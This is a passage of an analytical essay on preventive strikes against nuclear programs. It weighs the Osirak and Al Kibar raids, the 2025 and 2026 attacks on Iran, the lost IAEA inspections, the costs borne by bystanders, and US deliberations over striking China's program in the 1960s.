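Saddam wanted a bomb before the June 1981 raid, even though, as Braut-Hegghammer claims, Iraq had no weapons program yet. In private meetings from 1978 onwards, he repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. Iraq also bought surprisingly large amounts of natural uranium in 1980 and 1981. Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who later left Iraq, wrote that Saddam had ordered a bomb in December 1979, though his own co-author came to think that Hamza exaggerated. But Saddam lacked an organized way of getting a bomb before the raid. According to Arms Control Wonk (2005), the scientists' memoirs and interviews all date the secret enrichment effort to the days just after it.

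### Why Iraq had no bomb in 1991

Defenders of the raid point out that ten years later Iraq still had no nuclear weapon. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, argued that Israel had delayed Saddam just long enough. Saddam had no bomb when he fought Iran or when he invaded Kuwait, and after his defeat in 1991 sanctions and inspections kept him from getting one. Jeremy Tamsett made the fullest technical case, arguing that the loss of Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it never mastered. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower. The Foreign Policy Association's *The Lesson of Osirak* summarizes and disputes the argument of another defender, Kuperman, who adds that the 1991 war exposed the uranium program and finally persuaded Saddam to stop. Kuperman infers that Iran might also need bombing more than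 once.

The delay caused by the Osirak raid is the time between the date Iraq would have had a bomb without the raid and the date it would have had one after the raid if nothing else had intervened. Iraq had no bomb in 1991, but that does not establish either date, because the Gulf War interrupted its secret program before it could finish.

The second date is easier to estimate. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected them to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. David Albright, the former inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had two bombs by 1995 and enough uranium for three a year by 1997. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, also thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

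The two sides disagree about when Iraq would have had a bomb without the raid. If Osirak would have given it one in 1986, the raid delayed the bomb by eight or nine years. If France and the inspectors would have caught any misuse of the reactor, Osirak would never have produced a bomb, and the date depends on when Iraq would have turned to secret enrichment anyway. Reiter accepts that effective inspection might eventually have pushed Iraq to secret enrichment, but he thinks the raid made it do so sooner. If the raid made Iraq start enrichment in 1981 instead of 1986, for example, it brought an Iraqi bomb up to five years closer.

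Reiter also argues that a lack of plutonium was not what held Iraq back. In 1991 its scientists had still not solved several design problems that arise whether a weapon uses plutonium or enriched uranium. As in the example of the three teams, setting back one team makes no difference if another is slower. Tamsett could answer that the designers might have worked faster if they had expected a supply of plutonium, but there is little evidence that Osirak would have provided one. His estimate of the reactor's output, 25 kg a year, is three times Israel's estimate.

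The raid also left Iraq with the reactor's fuel, about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium that France had delivered in 1980. The fuel remained under IAEA safeguards. After invading Kuwait, Saddam ordered a crash program to turn safeguarded fuel into one or two weapons. According to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998), if the Gulf War had not intervened, the program would have succeeded in 1991 at the earliest. Iran's 60% enriched uranium, most of which probably survived the 2025 bombing, poses the same problem on a larger scale.

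The 1991 war and the inspectors ended the Iraqi program. According to Betts, the bombing missed a huge infrastructure that Western intelligence had known nothing about. The inspectors eliminated it or, as the Arms Control Association notes, converted it to permitted uses. Saddam had invaded Kuwait for reasons unrelated to Osirak. If the raid succeeded, it was because he invaded before his scientists had finished, and they might not have been so close without the raid.

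Betts goes further and finds no evidence that Israel delayed Iraq at all. That is too strong, because nobody can rule out that Saddam would have thrown out the inspectors and the French once the reactor was running, as Begin feared. Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion that the effects were mixed fits the record better. *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011) quotes her as saying that the most important effect was the "transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts, and reports her warning that Iraq was unusual and a poor guide to other countries.

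### Sixteen attacks compared

In a 2011 study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined all 16 known attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and asked whether each had delayed the target country's ability to build a bomb. Only the attacks on Osirak and Al Kibar came in peacetime. The rest took place during wars and included Allied attacks on Germany's program, raids in the Iran–Iraq War and the bombing of Iraq in 1991.

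They found that the peacetime strikes had caused modest delays. The wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed their targets or did not know where the important ones were. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) explain that the more successful strikes hit programs that Iraq and Syria had each concentrated in one place, which the attacker knew. Both countries also depended on foreign suppliers, whom an attack could scare off, as when France refused to go on helping Iraq.

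Iran in 2012 met none of these conditions. It had spread out its facilities, it might have had secret ones, and it had its own engineers to rebuild them. Fuhrmann and Kreps therefore doubted that bombing would work there. They also noted that the strikes that caused some delay came long before the target was close to a bomb, when the striker's case under international law is weakest.

Two peacetime strikes are very few to generalize from. Even if strikes succeeded only half the time, both would succeed one time in four. Israel carried out both and presumably chose targets it expected to destroy, so the results are weak evidence about the harder targets it left alone. The comparison also measures a country's ability to build a bomb rather than its determination. That is why Fuhrmann and Kreps can count as a modest success what Braut-Hegghammer counts as a long-term failure. Iraq lost a reactor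 and some years of progress, but it became more determined to build a bomb.

In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an October 2011 policy brief from International Security, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the two findings might fit together because the response depends on how far the program has got. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, particularly if suppliers stay away. One partway to producing its own material may go either way, since rebuilding will be expensive but a deterrent now looks more valuable. One that has mastered enrichment can rebuild quickly, and its officials and scientists have a career interest in doing so. She named Iran as a country where an attack could speed up work on a bomb, because it could make the material but its leaders had not agreed to build a weapon. She offered this as a plausible hypothesis, and in 2011 nobody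 had yet bombed a country at the third stage.

### Iran without inspectors

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Since then Iran has neither given up its nuclear program nor, as far as anyone knows, built a bomb. It has stayed in the NPT but has kept the IAEA out of all the bombed sites.

Inspectors lost a great deal of access. *Assessing the Fallout of Israel-U.S. Strikes on Iran*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, points out that before the war the IAEA regularly inspected all of Iran's active enrichment plants and published detailed reports on them. Nearly everything outsiders know about the stockpile, down to the last few kilograms, comes from those reports. The exact location of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan is still unknown.

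For a few weeks in 2026 it looked as though inspectors would return. In mid-June the presidents of the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war that had begun in February. Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium, the United States would waive sanctions, and the two sides would have 60 days to reach a wider agreement. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026), Grossi said the text explicitly put the IAEA in charge of supervising the nuclear work. He said of the inspections, "This is going to happen," reasoning that the agency could not supervise the work without inspecting it.

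The signatories were already contradicting each other about inspections. Vice President JD Vance had said inspectors would go to the bombed sites, and a day later Iran's foreign ministry said no such visits were scheduled. The memorandum provided for supervision, from which Grossi had to infer a right of access. The 60 days ran out in mid-August, and by mid-November no inspector had entered a bombed site. In the three months before the Board's November meeting, the agency's only inspections in Iran were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station that runs on Russian fuel.

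In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss resuming inspections while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and demanded that the agency keep what it learned confidential. Iran said it was still committed to safeguards and would apply them fully when "legal and actual conditions" allowed. The agency suggested that inspectors could return gradually.

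Western governments do not accept this explanation. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They also said that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Inspectors keep track of nuclear material much as auditors keep track of money, by checking each period's records against the last. After a long gap, they have to establish what happened to all the material that was there before, as well as weigh what is there now. The longer the gap, the more Iran could have moved or processed.

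### What a refusal proves

Iran's argument is self-serving, since a government with something to hide would make the same one, but it has some basis. Inspectors had visited Natanz and Fordow for years, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed both. Because declaring a site can help an enemy find it, a government that has been attacked may see inspection as a way of supplying targets, whether or not the agency has leaked anything.

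This weakens one of the most useful signals in arms control. Suppose other governments think there is a 20% chance that a certain state is secretly building a bomb. A state that is building one always refuses inspectors. In normal times, only 5% of states that are keeping the rules refuse. If this state refuses, the chance that it is cheating rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 83%

Now suppose an attack has frightened law-abiding states so much that half of them would refuse. The same refusal raises the chance of cheating only to

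0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%

A cautious government that needs to be 75% sure before it punishes anyone would have acted on the first refusal but will not act on the second. A government willing to strike when only 10% sure would act on either. The attack therefore makes it harder to assemble the cautious majority that joint enforcement needs, while the government most willing to strike has as much reason as before to strike again.

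An innocent state that no longer dares to let inspectors in also loses the chance to clear itself through inspection. If inspectors would catch nine violators in ten, a clean inspection cuts the 20% suspicion to about 2%, low enough to satisfy even the government with the 10% threshold.

In Iraq, monitoring also failed, even while inspectors were still at work. After 1981 they kept visiting the sites that Iraq had declared, and their reports helped convince other governments that it had no weapons program. Braut-Hegghammer calls this a false sense of security. Since Iran's refusal, other governments at least know that they lack information. But in both countries the attacks hit sites that inspectors could visit, and afterwards the most worrying activity was out of the inspectors' reach. A strike on a secret site does less damage to a treaty's monitoring than a strike on a declared one. Syria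 had never declared Al Kibar, so Israel's raid interrupted no inspections there.

### Whether fear of another strike favours restraint

A threshold state is one that could build a nuclear bomb quickly but has not done so. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) explains that this position is attractive because enemies may hold back for fear of provoking the state into building a bomb. The risk is that they attack before it does. Iran's threshold position did not protect it from attack in June 2025. Its leaders could conclude either that only a finished weapon would have kept them safe or that getting so close to one was the mistake.

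The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons*, published as the bombing began, argued that Israel might push Iran back slightly from the nuclear threshold for a while but had made a nuclear-armed Iran more likely in the long run. Eisenstadt accepts that the strikes could strengthen Iranians who want a bomb. But he argues that they also help those who prefer to keep the option open without using it, provided that Israel can still spy on the program and still bomb or sabotage it. Under those conditions, an Iranian official who wants to build a weapon has to explain how the country would finish it before Israel found out.

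An attack can make a bomb both more expensive to build and more valuable to the government that was attacked. Suppose a finished bomb is worth 20 units to a government, the program costs 12, and there is a 0.5 chance that someone stops it before it succeeds. The government expects 0.5 × 20 = 10 units, less than the cost, so it does not build. An attack then convinces it that it needs a deterrent, which doubles the bomb's value to 40, while having to rebuild raises the cost to 18. If the chance of being stopped is still 0.5, the government now expects 0.5 × 40 = 20 units, more than the cost, so it builds.

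| After the attack | Chance that someone stops the program | Expected value of building | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild openly | 0.7 | 12 | 18 | Hold back |
| Rebuild in secret, with little outside intelligence | 0.4 | 24 | 18 | Build |
| Rebuild in secret, with deep outside intelligence | 0.6 | 16 | 18 | Hold back |

In this example, the attack makes the government want a bomb twice as much, but it still holds back as long as the chance of being stopped stays above 55%. Iraq in the 1980s resembles the second row, because Western intelligence did not know its enrichment program existed. Eisenstadt's hope for Iran depends on Iran resembling the third.

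The record since June 2025 is compatible with his view. In June 2026 both Iran and the IAEA said that Iran had not been enriching uranium, but the agency could not check the bombed plants, and outside experts worried that Iran was moving its stockpile to undeclared places. A halt of a year and a half is also short, since Iraq's program took most of a decade to come within reach of a bomb. The people deciding whether to build a weapon have also changed. The attacks of February 2026 killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, who by American accounts had not authorized a weapon before the first strikes.

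This kind of restraint also takes constant effort to maintain. Israel has to keep its sources inside Iran, and Israel or the United States has to remain able and willing to bomb. With inspectors gone, intelligence agencies have to do the inspectors' work as well as their own. If Iran hunts down spies or digs a deeper tunnel, its chance of being stopped could fall too low to deter it. Eisenstadt himself says that much depends on whether the two countries can turn their military gains into a better nuclear deal or otherwise keep Iran from rebuilding.

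The threat that is supposed to restrain Iran also makes a deal harder to reach. If Washington withdraws the threat, Iran has less to fear from building a bomb, but if the threat remains, Iran has a reason, or at least a plausible excuse, to keep inspectors out, and nobody can confirm that it isn't building one. Braut-Hegghammer recommended in a brief that any strike be followed by steps to address the attacked state's own fears, since its leaders would otherwise probably continue their program. The June memorandum offered Iran relief from sanctions in exchange for diluting its uranium. Five months later, Iran was asking for an end to the threats, but the four Western governments wanted inspectors let in first.

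## What the striker pays and what others pay

When Friedrich Merz said that Israel was doing everyone's "dirty work", he assumed that Israel also bore the burden of doing it. The idea of the striker as a volunteer depends on that assumption.

The striker uses up munitions and may lose aircraft and crews. The attacked state may retaliate, and other governments may penalize the striker, for example by withholding arms. The fighting may also harm states that took no part in it.

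A government weighing a strike will consider the first three, because it bears them directly, but it has little reason to consider harm to outsiders. It has even less reason to consider deaths in the country it bombs, which outnumbered the striker's own in every case below.

### Two cheap raids

Israel lost no aircraft in the 1981 raid on Osirak, and Iraq, nine months into a war with Iran, did not retaliate. Apart from the condemnation in Resolution 487, the main penalty came from Washington. Within days of the raid, President Ronald Reagan held back four F-16 fighters that Israel had ordered, because American law lets buyers use such weapons only for limited purposes such as self-defence. After Israel bombed Beirut in July, he extended the suspension, which eventually covered sixteen aircraft. He lifted it on 17 August, about two months after it began. Prime Minister Menachem Begin narrowly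 won an election three weeks after the raid.

The raid on Osirak was harder on the IAEA, which had the reactor under safeguards, and left the agency weaker. Its General Conference cut off technical help to Israel in September 1981 and rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials a year later. The United States, the agency's largest contributor, then walked out and withheld its support for several months.

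Israel suffered even less for its 2007 raid on Syria, and the official silence afterwards helps explain why. Suppose Assad's government would lose 20 units in a war with Israel. If Israel boasted about the raid and Assad did nothing, he might lose 30 units of standing with his army and his allies, so he would do better to retaliate. If nobody admits the raid took place, few people know there is anything to avenge. He then loses perhaps 5 units by doing nothing, so he does better not to retaliate.

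Keeping a strike quiet only works if the attacked government wants that too. Assad did, because acknowledging what Israel had hit would have meant admitting that Syria had built a secret reactor. Iraq had no such reason in 1981, since Osirak was publicly known. Turkey also had to overlook the fuel tanks that Israeli aircraft dropped on its territory during the raid on Syria. Olmert apologized to the Turkish prime minister, and the matter ended there.

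### Twelve days of missiles

Iran retaliated in June 2025 by firing about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel, killing about 30 people and injuring more than 3,000. Shoham's comparison of the three attacks for the BESA Center lists the nuclear research centre at Dimona and a biological research centre among Iran's targets, and describes the retaliation as massive but largely without result. That may be a fair description for those two sites, but it is less fair for the rest of the country, where missiles wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute of Science, shut the oil refinery at Haifa and drove thousands of people from their homes. One estimate puts the war's total cost to Israel at $6 billion.

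In Iran, the government counted about 1,060 dead, and HRANA, a US-based Iranian human-rights group, counted 1,190, at least 436 of them civilians. That is 35 to 40 deaths for each one in Israel.

The operation went better for Israel than planners usually assume. Israel lost no crewed aircraft, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. It bombed missile launchers, some shortly before they could fire, which made the air campaign more expensive but the retaliation lighter. The retaliation still widened the war, because Israel responded to the missiles on 14 June by bombing Iranian gas and fuel sites for the first time.

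The United States bore part of the cost of defending Israel. It had stationed a THAAD battery there, which shoots down ballistic missiles near the end of their flight. According to American press reports, the United States fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, or slightly more, about a quarter of its stock. At roughly $13 million each, 150 interceptors cost nearly $2 billion. The United States received only 11 new ones in 2024, and at that rate would need about a decade to replace those it fired. American warships fired about 80 more interceptors of another type. Israel has not published a full count of the interceptors it fired.

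Outsiders suffered relatively little. Iran responded to the American bombing by firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving warning. One got through, and nobody died. The price of oil rose by 10 to 15 dollars a barrel and fell back within days of the ceasefire.

| Kind of cost | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | No aircraft lost | No aircraft lost | No crewed aircraft lost |
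| Retaliation | None | None | About 550 missiles and 1,000 drones; about 30 deaths in Israel |
| Penalties on the striker | UN condemnation; 16 American aircraft delayed; IAEA aid cut off | None of note | Condemnation by Russia, China and others; no sanctions |
| Harm to states that took no part | One French civilian dead; dispute at the IAEA | Fuel tanks dropped on Turkey | Missiles fired at a base in Qatar; brief rise in oil prices |
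| Deaths in the attacked country | 11, including the French civilian | 10 to about 36 | About 1,060 to 1,190 |

The first two raids give little support to the claim that a willing state carries a burden for everyone else, because the burden was light. Israel's burden was heavy in 2025, but American taxpayers paid for a large part of the interceptors. Shoham adds that American participation softened the diplomatic reaction, so the United States helped to reduce that part of the burden too.

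### Help from states that stood aside

Other governments contributed more than their public statements suggest. The United States supplied some of the intelligence for Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, then voted to condemn it. Israel had access to American satellite pictures. By Bob Woodward's account, the CIA's deputy director, Bobby Inman, found after the raid that Israel had used them to study Osirak, and then limited Israel to pictures of places near its borders.

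In June 2025 Jordan condemned Israel's attack on Iran and also shot down Iranian missiles and drones that crossed its territory. It said it was protecting its own airspace and would not become anyone's battlefield. France's defence minister said that French forces had destroyed several drones headed for Israel. Both countries had done something similar in April 2024, when Iran attacked Israel directly for the first time.

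Airspace is harder to classify as a contribution. Israeli aircraft flew over Syria and Iraq on their way to Iran. Iraq complained to the Security Council, while Syria's new government said nothing. Neither country could have stopped the flights, so the use of their airspace was not much of a contribution, though a Syrian protest would have embarrassed Israel and the United States.

Governments have good reasons to keep such help quiet. Jordan's public would resent any open partnership with Israel, and a state that admits to helping may become a target. Outsiders can therefore easily mistake a contributing state for a free rider, and they may overestimate the burden on the striker. A state that shoots down missiles aimed at the striker need not approve of the strike, but it still reduces the burden the striker would face if it struck again.

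### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the war was still going on in December. President Trump said Iran had restarted its nuclear program and was developing missiles that could reach the United States. His administration also pointed to the Iranian government's killing of thousands of protesters that winter. Al-Shalchi (2026) reports in *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* that one of the main goals was to bring down the government in Tehran.

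That was a much larger aim than delaying a bomb, and the choice of targets reflected it. In June 2025, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Israel deliberately avoided targeting Iran's political leaders. In 2026 an Israeli air strike killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, along with dozens of other senior figures. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the attackers concentrated on Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile and drone sites, and airfields.

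The bombing lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. Al-Shalchi reports that it wiped out Iran's air force and nearly all of its navy except for small speedboats. The government survived. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, and the new leadership took a harder line.

Counts of the dead in Iran range from about 3,400 to 7,650. On the first day, American missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed 156 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. Lebanon's health ministry reports another 4,386 deaths from the renewed war between Israel and Hezbollah. Israel has lost 73 people and the United States at least 23.

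Iran could do only limited damage to the two countries that had attacked it, but its Gulf neighbours were closer and easier to hurt. It fired at American bases in their territory, then at their energy plants and the desalination plants that supply almost all the drinking water in Kuwait and Qatar. A strike on the Ras Laffan gas complex in March cut Qatar's capacity to export liquefied gas by 17%, and repairs may take three to five years. By late 2026 the six Gulf monarchies had counted a combined 77 dead, four more than Israel, although some of the Saudi dead were victims of Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen.

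Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain began as bystanders to a war that two other governments had chosen, but eventually attacked Iran themselves. Many more countries helped with air defence, including France, Jordan and Ukraine. One French and one British service member died.

Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had travelled. The Week's *Distrust lingers despite US-Iran peace deal framework* (2026) reports that only two to five ships a day were getting through in mid-June, compared with more than 100 before the war. The price of Brent crude, the usual oil benchmark, changed with conditions in the strait.

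| Date in 2026 | Brent crude, dollars a barrel | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | About 72 | Before the war |
| 31 March | 118 | Strait largely closed |
| 1 July | 72 | Interim deal in force |
| 23 October | Above 116 | Talks stalled, American blockade of Iran |
| 3 December | 93 | Most exports flowing, ships still under attack |

The shortage hit Asia first, because China, India, Japan and South Korea normally take three quarters of the oil that passes through the strait. Vietnam, Pakistan and Bangladesh ran short of fuel, and the Philippines declared a state of emergency. In March the United Nations Development Programme estimated that the war could cost Arab economies $120 billion to $194 billion in lost output. The world economy held up better than many had feared. In July the International Monetary Fund still expected it to grow 3% in 2026, partly because investment in AI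 was making up for the damage.

### A deal and its collapse

AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the American and Iranian presidents signed an interim deal on 17 June that traded sanctions relief for diluted uranium and immediately let Iran sell its oil freely. The next day, tankers sailed through the strait and Washington lifted the naval blockade it had imposed in April, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026).

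Closing the strait had given Iran something to bargain with. Importers in Asia had no quarrel with Iran, but their losses put pressure on Washington to settle. In that sense, harming bystanders was part of how Iran fought, and a striker that ignores such harm may later face demands for concessions in return for ending it.

Within a week of the deal, Iran said it had closed the strait again because of fighting between Israel and Hezbollah, ABC News reported. In July Iran attacked commercial ships, the ceasefire collapsed, and the United States renewed its blockade. *The Iran peace deal expires* (MacCammon, 2026) says the deal's expiry in August removed the last framework restraining the conflict.

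Both sides then held to their demands. Hislop (2026), in *Iran Hormuz Talks Stall as Oil Tops $116*, reports that Iran wanted the blockade lifted, while Washington wanted the strait open and concessions on the nuclear program. Iran's ambassador to Pakistan said Tehran had offered to trade one for the other, but an Iranian news agency then denied that Iran had made any new offer. At the start of December, Trump said Washington no longer saw a need for an agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026).

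By then traders had partly adapted. *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (Pan, 2026) reports that Gulf oil exports in November were above 80% of their pre-war level, although several tankers had hit mines in the strait that week. Some owners send their ships through at night with their tracking systems off (Ship & Bunker, *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist*, 2026) and transfer the oil to other tankers in safer water. Exports continue despite strikes on Saudi energy sites and ports (AsiaOne, *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June*, 2026). Oil still costs about 30% more than before the war.

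The war has hurt the strikers as well. By November the Pentagon had spent an estimated $48.3 billion, and researchers at Brown University calculated in May that higher fuel prices had already cost American consumers $40 billion. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that the war is draining American weapons stocks and political support. In November the Republicans lost control of Congress, and many observers partly blamed the war.

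### Should the 2025 strikes carry the bill?

If the strikes of June 2025 led to the war of 2026, their toll was among the highest of any attempt at arms control. If the war had separate causes, the earlier table lists nearly all of the strikes' toll.

There is a good case for connecting the second attack to the strikes of 2025. The same two governments attacked the same country, and preventing an Iranian bomb was again among their reasons. The 2025 strikes had left the uranium in place and the inspectors without access, so the dispute they were meant to settle was still open. They had also weakened Iran's air defences, which made a second attack less risky. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's study reports that its contributors believed from the start that the ceasefire of June 2025 might be only a pause before a wider and longer war.

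In November 2025, Shoham expected the diplomatic consequences to be bearable, though he listed regional escalation as a possibility.

The case for treating 2026 separately is also strong. Neither the killing of protesters in the winter of 2025–26 nor the attempt to overthrow the government was related to Iran's nuclear programme, and most of the targets were conventional. Iran's behaviour also changed with the aim of the attack. In 2025 it gave warning before firing at Al Udeid, while in 2026, with its leader dead and its survival at stake, it fired on its neighbours and closed the strait. Much of the harm to bystanders therefore seems to have come from the attempt at regime change, which was not necessary to delay a bomb.

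It makes more sense to charge the 2025 strikes with a share of the cost than to choose between all and nothing. The share is the amount by which they raised the chance of the later war:

(chance of war after the strikes − chance of war without them) × cost of the war

If the chance of such a war would have been 20% without the strikes and they raised it to 50%, their cost should include 30% of the war's cost. Counting only American military spending, that is $14.5 billion. Even an increase of about 12 percentage points would add $6 billion, as much as the whole twelve-day war is estimated to have cost Israel. Someone who thinks the strikes made a big war less likely, by removing some of the urgency, would subtract from their cost instead.

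Nobody knows how likely a later war was with or without the strikes, but the open dispute, Iran's weaker defences and the absence of inspectors suggest that the strikes made one more likely.

### When a strike pays for the striker but not for the group

The striker's calculation wrongly omits the losses of bystanders, which is the free-driver problem again, and the losses that allies bear on the striker's behalf. Suppose a strike would bring the striker 8 units of safety. The operation and the retaliation would cause losses of 10 units, but an ally would bear 4 of these through its air defences. Nine other states would each lose 1 unit through higher fuel prices and disrupted trade.

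| Who | Gain | Loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striker | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| Ally | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Nine bystanders together | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| All eleven states | 8 | 19 | −11 |

The striker goes ahead because it ends up 2 units better off, although the eleven states together end up 11 units worse off. Without the ally's help, striking would have left it 2 units worse off, so it would not have struck. Air defence saves lives after missiles are launched, but a government that can count on it beforehand has less reason not to strike.

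Defenders of strikes rightly object that the table leaves out what the ally and the bystanders gain if the strike prevents a weapon. Iran's neighbours would be in danger in a nuclear war. They would also face an Iran that could close the strait while its nuclear weapons deterred retaliation, and perhaps a regional arms race, since Saudi Arabia's crown prince has said that his country would follow if Iran built a bomb. If each of the ten other states gains *b* units from the strike, the total becomes 10b − 11. This is positive once *b* is above 1.1, so a modest benefit to each of enough states can justify a strike that looked wasteful.

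Whether a strike is worth its cost to other states depends on how much it reduces the danger. Suppose a nuclear war in the Gulf would cost the Arab states $5 trillion. A strike that costs them $5 billion, as a short war with a brief rise in oil prices might, is worth it to them if it cuts the chance of a nuclear war by more than 0.1 percentage points. The strikes of June 2025 could plausibly have met that threshold. A war that costs them $150 billion has to cut the chance by more than 3 percentage points, but American estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb did not change after the bombing of 2026.

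Some of what bystanders lose goes to other bystanders. When oil rises by 20 dollars a barrel, an importer such as Pakistan pays the extra and an exporter outside the Gulf receives it. The net loss to the world comes from the oil that never reaches the market, the damaged plants and the deaths. But Pakistan still pays the higher price, even though it gains much less from a non-nuclear Iran than Saudi Arabia does, and it has no way to get compensation.

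Strikers have hardly ever paid compensation. Israel agreed to compensate the family of the French engineer who died at Osirak. The Security Council considered Iraq entitled to redress, but Israel paid it nothing.

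## Weapons programs that no state attacked

Arguments about preventive strikes often cite Iraq, Syria and Iran because other states bombed their nuclear facilities. A fair estimate of how often a state is willing to strike must also include the programs that no state attacked.

Bélanger (2018), in *The Reputation for Restraint*, lists 25 countries that built nuclear weapons or explored building them. Nine built them, and nobody bombed their programs before they succeeded. Thirteen stopped without being bombed, including Sweden, Brazil, Egypt and Taiwan. Other states attacked the programs of the remaining three, Germany, Iraq and Iran, as well as that of Syria, which is not on the list.

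Most programs therefore end without producing a nuclear weapon or being attacked. By Bélanger's count, the United States drew up plans to attack seven of the 25 countries, but up to 2018 Iraq's was the only program it had attacked in peacetime.

### Which programs governments think of attacking

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied why states attack some nuclear programs and not others. They collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons, and compared them with pairs of states in which the possible attacker did neither.

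Including abandoned plans gives a better picture of what holds governments back, but researchers have to judge when discussion becomes serious consideration. McGeorge Bundy, President John F. Kennedy's national security assistant, dismissed the White House discussions about China as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that officials had done a good deal of planning and that Bundy was at the centre of it. Any such data set also leaves out plans that are still secret.

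The cases in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* show that states had attacked three nuclear programs by 2000 (Germany's, Iraq's and Iran's). They had seriously considered attacking six others (those of Israel, China, South Africa, India, Pakistan and North Korea) but did not. All six countries acquired nuclear weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its own. As far as anyone knows, none of the three attacked countries has built any.

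That contrast makes bombing look more effective than it was. Germany and Iraq lost wars, and those defeats did more to end their programs than the raids did. Governments also tend to plan attacks on programs that look likely to succeed, so a high success rate among the six is to be expected.

In the 2010 study, a state was more likely to attack another's weapons program, or seriously consider it, when the two had a history of violent conflict, when the state with the program was highly authoritarian, or when their foreign policies were far apart. Chance alone would produce a link with violent conflict this strong only about once in 200 times. Fox and colleagues later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figure, which confirms the arithmetic but not the judgments behind the data.

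Fuhrmann gives the example of Algeria, which may have wanted a bomb and had poor relations with Israel. But the two had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors. Every non-nuclear state that was attacked was undemocratic, while Australia, Britain, France and India all considered or built nuclear weapons without being attacked.

Fuhrmann expects governments considering a raid to weigh whether it would work and what consequences they would face, but he notes that many of these factors had no significant effect in the 2010 analysis. With so few strikes, a statistical test can easily miss a real effect. It is also possible that fear of retaliation stops governments from ordering an attack but not from planning one, and the four cases below fit that explanation.

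### China before its first test

One adviser recalled that Kennedy saw a Chinese nuclear test as "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Kennedy wondered aloud whether "kind of an anonymous airplane" might destroy China's nuclear facilities. American aircraft could reach them, but the U.S. military chiefs advised in April 1963 that an open attack was unrealistic. They expected that attacking alone would lead to retaliation and escalation, and would be hard to justify to other countries. They wrote that Soviet cooperation could be "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence".

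The United States therefore sought Soviet cooperation. In July 1963 Kennedy sent W. Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban and to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against China's program or accept American action. Kennedy had even raised the idea of giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that Moscow disliked, though his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved in it. Khrushchev was not interested. Although he was quarrelling bitterly with China, he could hardly plot with Washington against another communist state, and he told Harriman that having the bomb would make China "more restrained".

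Taiwan was more eager. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed sending commandos if the United States provided transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would simply shoot the planes down. He did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba he had approved in 1961.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed a study of the options in April 1964. He thought an attack might set China back four or five years, after which it would probably have rebuilt underground. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the United States might not know where all the important sites were. He also doubted that the danger justified the risk, because he expected a nuclear-armed China to remain cautious and the balance of power in Asia to change little.

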